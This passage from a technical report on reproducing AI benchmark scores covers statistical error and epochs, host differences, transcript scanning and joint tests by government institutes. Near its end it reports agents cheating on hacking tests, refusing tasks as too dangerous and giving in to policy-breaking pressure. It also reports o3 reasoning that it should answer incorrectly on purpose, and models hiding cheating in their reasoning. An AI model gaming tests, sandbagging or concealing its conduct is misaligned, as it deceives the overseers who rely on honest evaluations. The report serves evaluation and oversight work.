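Moonshot AI also measured how closely each host's decisions to call a tool matched those of its official service. It first ran the official service several times and found that its decisions matched those of its own earlier runs only about 76% of the time on this measure, so it accepted any host above 73%. Chutes scored 68% and fell below the threshold.

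vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how one such gap arose. An engineer ran an earlier Kimi K2 model on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model often just continued the user's text. It had also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt, and it rejected calls whose labels were slightly irregular. With the prompt faults fixed, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. In many of the remaining failures, the model tried to use tools that the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot's own service prevents with an extra component.

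An Inspect log might not reveal faults like these. It records the messages Inspect sent to the host, which the host then turns into the text the model reads. Two testers could have identical prompts in their logs even though their models read different text. Hosts also differ in speed and in how much text they let the model handle at once, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), so a long agent run may fit on one host and fail on another. Anyone checking a score should use the same host as the original tester.

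### Updates, withdrawn models, graders and live websites

A provider can also change a closed model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name, and outsiders have little means of ruling this out. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the closest versions available to programmers. The researchers couldn't confirm that each pair used the same model, because providers generally don't reveal which exact version wrote a reply. Testers can check for changes by rerunning a fixed set of questions before comparing a new score with an old one, although a small set will catch only large changes.

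Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun the test. They can only rescore the saved answers, if the original tester kept them and is willing to share them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew two models before METR could run them in Inspect.

Grading models can also grade the same answer differently each time. If a grader passes a borderline answer in four gradings out of five, that adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance for that question, even if the tested model gives the same answer every time. If regrading one saved set of answers moves the score by two points, running the tested model more times won't remove that uncertainty unless the tester also runs the grader more times.

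Finally, the test environment may change. Agents in GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, search the live web, where a page may have moved or started blocking automated visitors since the first run. Some of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured on GAIA may have come from the web rather than the agents. Frozen copies of the pages would prevent this. If a test needs the live web, running the models being compared in the same week at least gives them similar conditions.

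### Variation between questions and within a question

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows how to estimate the random error in a benchmark score. He treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Some questions are easier for the model than others, so the score depends partly on which ones the benchmark includes. This is the variation between questions. The model may also answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, which is the variation within a question.

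If a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times (that is, in *K* epochs), the variance of the average score is

(between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*.

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding questions reduces both kinds of variation, but adding epochs reduces only the variation within a question.

Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of 200 questions. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so the total variance per question is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Assume 0.06 of this is within-question variance and the other 0.18 is between-question variance. With one epoch, the standard error is √(0.24 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

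If another tester reruns the same 200 questions under the same conditions, the variation between questions affects both scores equally and cancels out in the difference between them. Only the within-question variance remains, and it counts twice because each run has its own. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.06 ÷ 200), or 2.45 points. The two scores should differ by no more than 1.96 times that, about 4.8 points, 95% of the time. If both testers use four epochs, this limit halves to 2.4 points.

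### Why the published standard error is the wrong yardstick

If a developer's report gives any measure of uncertainty, it is usually just the standard error of 3.5 points. This shows how much the score might have changed if the benchmark had used 200 different questions of the same kind. Readers need that figure to judge the model's general skill, but it doesn't show how much the score might change in a rerun, which uses the same questions.

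A reader who treated the two runs as tests on different questions would accept a gap of up to 9.6 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.46), which is twice the correct range. Judged by the published standard error, a rerun that scored 8 points lower would look like ordinary noise. But two identical runs would differ by that much less than 1% of the time, so the tester should look for a difference in the prompt, the host or the model version.

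The published figure can be even less suitable for judging reruns when the questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For DROP, a reading test, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. He is right to recommend this correction for judging a model's reading skill in general, but it doesn't apply to a rerun, which uses the same passages.

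The correct range depends on the within-question variance, which takes at least two epochs to measure. If a model gets *c* answers right out of *K* on a question, the variance estimate for that question is *c*(*K* − *c*) ÷ (*K*(*K* − 1)). For example, three right answers out of four give 3 × 1 ÷ (4 × 3) = 0.25. The tester averages these estimates over all the questions. An Inspect log holds the score for every epoch, so anyone with the log can do this calculation. If the developer ran only one epoch, the second tester can use its own repeats instead, provided it has the same model and harness.

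### How many epochs?

The table continues the example of 200 questions. The last column assumes that both testers use the same number of epochs.

| Epochs | Standard error of the score | Range within which two runs agree 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Running ten epochs instead of one costs ten times as much and lowers the standard error by only half a point, so a tester who wants to know the model's general skill would gain far more from adding questions. The extra epochs are more useful if others need to check the score, because they narrow the range of scores from identical runs by two-thirds.

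A second tester's extra runs can't make up for a developer running its test only once. If the developer ran one epoch and the second tester ran four, the range is 3.8 points, and unlimited reruns by the second tester would narrow it only to 3.4. Developers who expect others to check an important result should therefore run several epochs themselves.

Testers sometimes underestimate the standard error by treating repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions. For example, four epochs on 200 questions give 800 answers. Treating these as answers to 800 questions gives a standard error of 1.7 points instead of the correct 3.1. Miller's method averages each question's answers first, then calculates the standard error from the 200 averages.

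Small tests need more epochs. Inspect Evals used to ask contributors to investigate any gap of more than 5% between a port and the original. On a test with 40 questions and the same variances as before, two identical runs score within about 10.7 points of each other 95% of the time. Each question is worth 2.5 points, so a tolerance of 5 points allows a difference of two questions. Two identical runs would fail that check by chance about a quarter of the time, and a port that really lowered the model's score by 5 points would pass it more than half the time.

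The number of epochs each tester needs is roughly 7.7 × the within-question variance ÷ (the number of questions × the tolerance squared). For a tolerance of 5 points on those 40 questions, that is 7.7 × 0.06 ÷ (40 × 0.05²), or 4.6, so each tester needs five epochs. If the within-question variance were 0.15, as it could be for an erratic agent, each would need twelve. A few trial epochs on part of the test can show which variance is more accurate before the full run.

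These formulas cover only variation that affects each question separately. If a host drops the reasoning setting for an afternoon, many answers change at once, and ten epochs run that afternoon will give a precise but wrong score. Spreading the epochs over several days makes such a fault easier to notice.

Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. As in METR's paired test, the tester should subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, assuming no within-question variance. In another of his examples, the smallest gap a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one epoch, or 7.5 points with ten.

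Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variation somewhere else. For example, if a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions in a true-or-false test, temperature zero makes it certain to succeed on every question with a chance above 50% and certain to fail on the rest. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance. The average can shift too. If the chances run from one-third to 100%, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, even though the model is the same. Temperature zero is reasonable for checking for software faults, but for a published score it's better to use the temperature at which people will run the model, with more epochs to reduce the variation.

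### Equal averages can hide unstable behaviour

Within-question variance is also a property of the model, so testers lose useful information if they only average over it. For example, two agents can both score 60% even though one solves the same 60% of the tasks every time and the other has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Same tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
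| Within-question variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Range for two runs of 200 tasks | 0 points | 9.6 points |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 60% | 8% |

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds would prefer the first agent, because it can find out which cases that agent gets wrong and give those to people. In a hacking test, the second agent is more dangerous because it needs to succeed only once.

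Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA's validation set and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. For each task, they took the share of the five runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculated (2*p* − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency.

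This is Miller's within-question variance in another form, since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). With enough runs, the model in the 200-question example would have a consistency of 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.76, and the two agents in the table would have 1 and 0.04. With only five runs, an erratic agent would look steadier than it is. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04, because some tasks would by luck have five successes or five failures.

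Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which also includes how well agents cope with reworded instructions and judge their own chances of success. The amount of text and computing an agent used also varied a lot between attempts at the same task, especially on GAIA, so a token limit might stop one attempt but not the next.

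Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The consistency formula may also explain part of the pattern, because it counts an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. A model that solves only 10% of the tasks can't have a true consistency below 0.64, however erratic it is. Consistency is therefore best read alongside accuracy.

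Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement for testing agents. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that testers report how much the results vary on each task. Publishing the number of successes per task would be enough, and wouldn't reveal any questions or answers. A second tester could use the same numbers to work out how closely a rerun should match.

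## What can a government institute establish from a developer's logs and a rerun?

Suppose again that a developer reports a score of 20% on a hacking test, but this time it gives a government institute the logs. The institute can check the score in four ways, listed here roughly in order of cost:

| Check | What the institute needs | What it can show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Settings and full transcripts | Why the model passed or failed | The developer may have left out or altered some runs |
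| Rescore the outputs | The scoring code, the answers and any grading model | The score follows from the recorded outputs | The outputs may not be typical or genuine |
| Rerun the same configuration | The same model, scaffold and sandbox | The model performs at about this level in this set-up | The set-up may be faulty or too weak |
| Rerun with its own elicitation | Skilled staff, time and a larger budget | The model can do at least this much | A better method might get more out of it |

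Reading a few transcripts is cheap, but reading thousands can cost more than rescoring them with ordinary code.

### What scores hide

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, describe running each of Cybench's 40 difficult hacking tasks ten times with a generous token budget. The scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. The scores therefore reflected the models' willingness as well as their skill, and a criminal who found a way around the refusals might get much further. A rerun would probably have produced the same low scores.

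*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes an audit of 6,390 transcripts at AISI, which found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer.

An institute can also use logs to find scores that are too high. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating, which it defines as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. In at least 4.8% of the logs, an agent passed by cheating, for example by overloading the server until it crashed. The share was at least 0.3% on Cybench, where some agents looked up the answers online. Three of the four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and the other from o3, so cheating can distort a comparison between models more than the small overall share suggests.

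Testers can also use transcripts to find out why their results differ. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which to use, and CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the other testers had published, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit an approved list of sites.

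In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that the more capable models failed more often than the weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the scorer had been right, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

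Part of that increase could be an artefact, because removing tasks that models usually fail raises the average even if those tasks are sound. But the researchers later found that another group had already reported many of the same faults, which suggests most of them are real.

They also used the logs to study how often agents give in to pressure from customers, which the score doesn't measure. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

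### Using language models to read logs

Some evaluations use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can read that much, so institutes use software to find the parts worth reading. AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over Inspect logs. A scanner can be a keyword search or a language model told what to look for.

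In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the model's F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged transcripts that are refusals with the share of refusals that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

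Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Mohl and colleagues, whose team included AISI staff, tested Inspect Scout scanners on harder problems and compared the results with human judgements:

| What the scanner looked for | F1 with GPT-5.4 | F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent could pass by guessing | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Agents with access to the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unclear instructions about the answer's format | 0.30 | 0.37 |
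| Broken tools | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The scanners often lacked context. For example, they reported missing software in CORE-Bench, where installing the software is part of the task. CAISI's scanners had similar trouble with hacking tests and became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. A developer that wants an institute to check its logs should therefore supply the solutions as well.

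These scanners were imperfect but still found real faults. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must run three programs and report the labels in the resulting chart. GPT-5.4 took the labels from the chart's source code without running all three programs. A human reviewer who saw only the correct answer might miss this.

Anyone who uses a scanner has to choose the model, the instructions, and how much of the transcript it reads at once. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, call this a "garden of forking paths", in which a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Their tool, also called Transect, builds on Inspect Scout. It saves the instructions and settings, and links each label to the part of the transcript it describes, so that a second reader can check the label.

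The demonstration of Transect used a single run in which an agent and its helpers used 13 million tokens to write a research paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed them in outputs that were labelled as something else, since each output could have only one label. Repeating the labelling can't determine which explanation is right, because the model could make the same mistake all five times.

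Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that using language models to read logs brings back the problems of automatic grading. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. This is convincing for refusals but much less so for broken tools, where the scanners did badly. An institute should treat a scanner's flags as places to look, and should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

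### Which runs did the developer hand over?

Mohl and colleagues calculate how many unflagged transcripts a tester needs to rule out a fault that affects 5% of transcripts. If 5% are faulty and a scanner catches half of those, it has a 2.5% chance of flagging any given transcript. The chance of no flags in 120 transcripts is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. So 120 transcripts without a flag are fairly good evidence that the fault affects fewer than 5% of transcripts.

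This works only if the 120 transcripts are a random sample. If the developer picked them, the institute can't use them to draw conclusions about the rest. The institute should ask for every log and choose its own sample.

The developer can also choose which runs to hand over. In a test of dangerous skills, the developer benefits from a low score. On the 200-question test from the previous section, scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the developer runs the test five times and hands over only the lowest result, the score will be about 2 points too low on average. Choosing the weakest of several prompts could lower the score much further.

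An institute can reduce this risk by agreeing on the prompt, the limits and the number of runs before the developer starts. It could also use the request identifiers in the logs to check them against the developer's server records, but it would have to rely on the developer to look up those records. The identifiers are much more useful to a regulator that can demand the records.

Someone can rewrite an Inspect log without leaving a trace. To make later changes detectable, the developer could send the institute a cryptographic hash of each log as soon as the run ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and if the file changed afterward, its new hash would almost certainly not match the original. The hash can't reveal changes made before the developer calculated it.

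The institute can also rerun a few dozen randomly chosen samples. This should expose a log that someone has largely invented, but not one with a few altered results, because the model's answers vary between runs.

### Rescoring the outputs

If ordinary code scored the test, rescoring should give exactly the developer's number. Any difference means the code, the answers or the outputs have changed. But rescoring with the same code repeats any bug in it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in METR's tests that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%, so an independent scorer is useful here too.

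When a model does the grading, some scores may change even if nobody has made a mistake. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two grading models disagreed with people about whether an agent had behaved safely. Across the nine languages tested, one disagreed in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Both usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the grading models treated the request as harmless.

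The human graders could see the grading models' verdicts while making their own, which may have made them agree with the models more often. The real disagreement could therefore be larger.

A grader's errors can change a score substantially when they are mostly in one direction. If a model grader wrongly passes 18 transcripts out of 100 and wrongly fails 5, the pass rate is 13 points too high. Rescoring with the same grader would give almost the same inflated score, so an institute should also have people grade a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts.

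### How close does a rerun have to be?

Suppose the institute reruns the 200-question test in the developer's configuration and gets a score 2 points higher than the developer's. To judge whether this confirms the developer's score, the institute needs a margin, which is the largest gap that wouldn't affect its decision. Here the margin is 5 points.

The institute then has to show that the true gap is less than 5 points in either direction, using an equivalence test. This combines two tests, one to rule out a gap of +5 or more and one to rule out a gap of −5 or less. If each has a 5% risk of error, the institute can do both at once by checking that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

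With one epoch each, the standard error of the gap is 2.45 points. The interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 2.45, or about −2 to 6. The upper end exceeds the margin, so the rerun doesn't confirm the score. With four epochs each, the standard error halves and the interval is about 0 to 4, which is within the margin, so the rerun confirms the score.

| Epochs by each party | 90% interval if the observed gap is 2 | Within 5 points? | Chance of confirming a score when the true gap is zero |
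|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 to 6.0 | No | 31% |
| 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 | Yes, narrowly | 79% |
| 4 | 0.0 to 4.0 | Yes | 99% |

The last column shows why one epoch is a poor basis for a check. With one epoch, the institute would fail to confirm the developer's score more than two times out of three, even if the configuration had the same true score for both parties. If the developer ran only one epoch, the institute can never do better than the result in the second row, however often it repeats the test.

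Accepting the developer's score whenever the two scores don't differ significantly would be simpler, but the less testing an institute did, the more likely it would be to approve a wrong score. A failure to find a significant difference may just mean that the institute collected too little data. If it reran only 20 of the questions once, the gap would have to exceed about 15 points to be significant, so the institute could find a gap of 12 points and still report "no significant difference".

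With ten epochs each, by contrast, a gap of 2 points is statistically significant, with a 90% interval of 0.7 to 3.3 points. The two set-ups probably differ slightly, but not enough to matter for the decision.

The institute has to choose the margin before it sees the result, because otherwise it could choose one that gives the answer it wants. The right margin depends on the decision. If a score of 40% would trigger extra safeguards and the developer reports 20%, a margin of 10 points may be narrow enough. If the developer reports 38%, even 5 points is too wide.

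For dangerous skills, an institute may care only whether the developer's score is too low. It can then ignore the lower end of the interval. In the example with one epoch, the upper end is 6, so the rerun still doesn't rule out that the developer's score is more than 5 points too low.

### What happened when institutes tested together

Government institutes have run several joint exercises, mainly to compare methods. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same three question-answering benchmarks, according to NIST. They recorded their choices of prompt, temperature and maximum answer length so they could discuss how these affected the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan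 and the UK, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the earlier exercises showed that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise, which tested agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests in its Moonshot toolkit, while other countries translated the tasks and graded the results. This division of work made good use of people who spoke the languages, but it didn't test whether several institutes could independently get the same score.

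The other half, on hacking, came closer. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They used CAISI's version of Cybench and its agents, and UK AISI suggested code to convert the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. All three first ran a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed different settings, so most of the published comparisons are between settings rather than between institutes.

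Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no clear effect on the scores. When the institutes removed the Python tool, agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token limit also made almost no difference, but these models were fairly weak, and AISI's later study found large gains from higher limits on some tests.

Higher temperatures lowered Model E's scores but had little effect on Model F's, probably because two other sampling settings limited Model F to its more probable tokens, while Model E had no such limits. Testers who agree on a temperature but leave the other sampling settings at their defaults can therefore still be running different tests.

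The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Readers can correct it only because the report also includes the detailed results.

Institutes have also tested models together before release, without necessarily repeating the developer's tests. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its UK counterpart ran "separate but complementary tests" on it. Running different tests covers more of a model's abilities in the limited time before release, but it provides little evidence about whether someone else could reproduce the developer's scores.

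### Adding the institute's own elicitation

A successful rerun of the developer's configuration shows that the model scores about 20% with that prompt, scaffold and budget. To find out whether someone else could get a higher score from the model, the institute has to try better prompts, more tools and larger budgets.

If this raises the score to 35%, the institute has shown that the model can do more than the developer reported, as long as the transcripts show no cheating. If the score stays at 20%, the evidence that the model can't do better is weaker, because the institute may also have missed the best method. That evidence is stronger if the institute has spent several weeks on the model and raised the scores of similar models with the same techniques.

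Rerunning the developer's configuration first helps, even if the institute mainly cares about the model's full ability. If the institute starts with its own scaffold and gets 35%, it can't tell how much of the increase over the developer's reported score comes from the scaffold and how much from a mistake in the developer's test. If it first gets 20% with the developer's configuration and then 35% with its own, the difference comes from the changes it made.

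An institute with good logs but little time might reasonably skip the exact rerun of a dangerous-capability test, though it would learn less about the developer's reliability.

### When both parties get the same wrong answer

In the joint hacking exercise, both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. The task needed a file from the internet that opened in an ordinary browser, but the sandbox couldn't find the website's address. A second institute with the same sandbox would have got the same score of zero, and running more epochs would not have revealed the problem. In another task, four of the ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a file.

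A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. One of the models in the fraud and leaks tests handled sensitive information more safely in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thought the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, it could become less safe as its Farsi improved, and another institute could have repeated the test perfectly and still wrongly concluded that its safeguards were stronger in Farsi.

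Rerunning a test with the same scaffold also doesn't remove leaked answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds included real test items among its solved examples. The researchers noticed this in the logs only after they finished testing the agent. Anyone who used that scaffold as instructed would have had the same leak.

If a model has learned the answers during training, the harness may contain no sign of it. In one CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key without first looking for it, apparently because it had memorised the key. Mohl and colleagues weren't sure whether to call this a fault, since the key was public and a real attacker could have known it. An institute can write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the model still does well, but this is expensive.

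Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained the folder name "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high physics score would be penalised, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". If the developer and the institute use the same harness, the same clues appear in both runs, and the model may underperform in both.

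The institute can search the model's reasoning for such remarks, but their absence proves little. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models in AISI's hacking tests rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were cheating. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases. A model could likewise recognise a test without mentioning it. The institute would get better evidence by removing clues that the tasks are tests, making them look more like ordinary work and checking whether the score changes.
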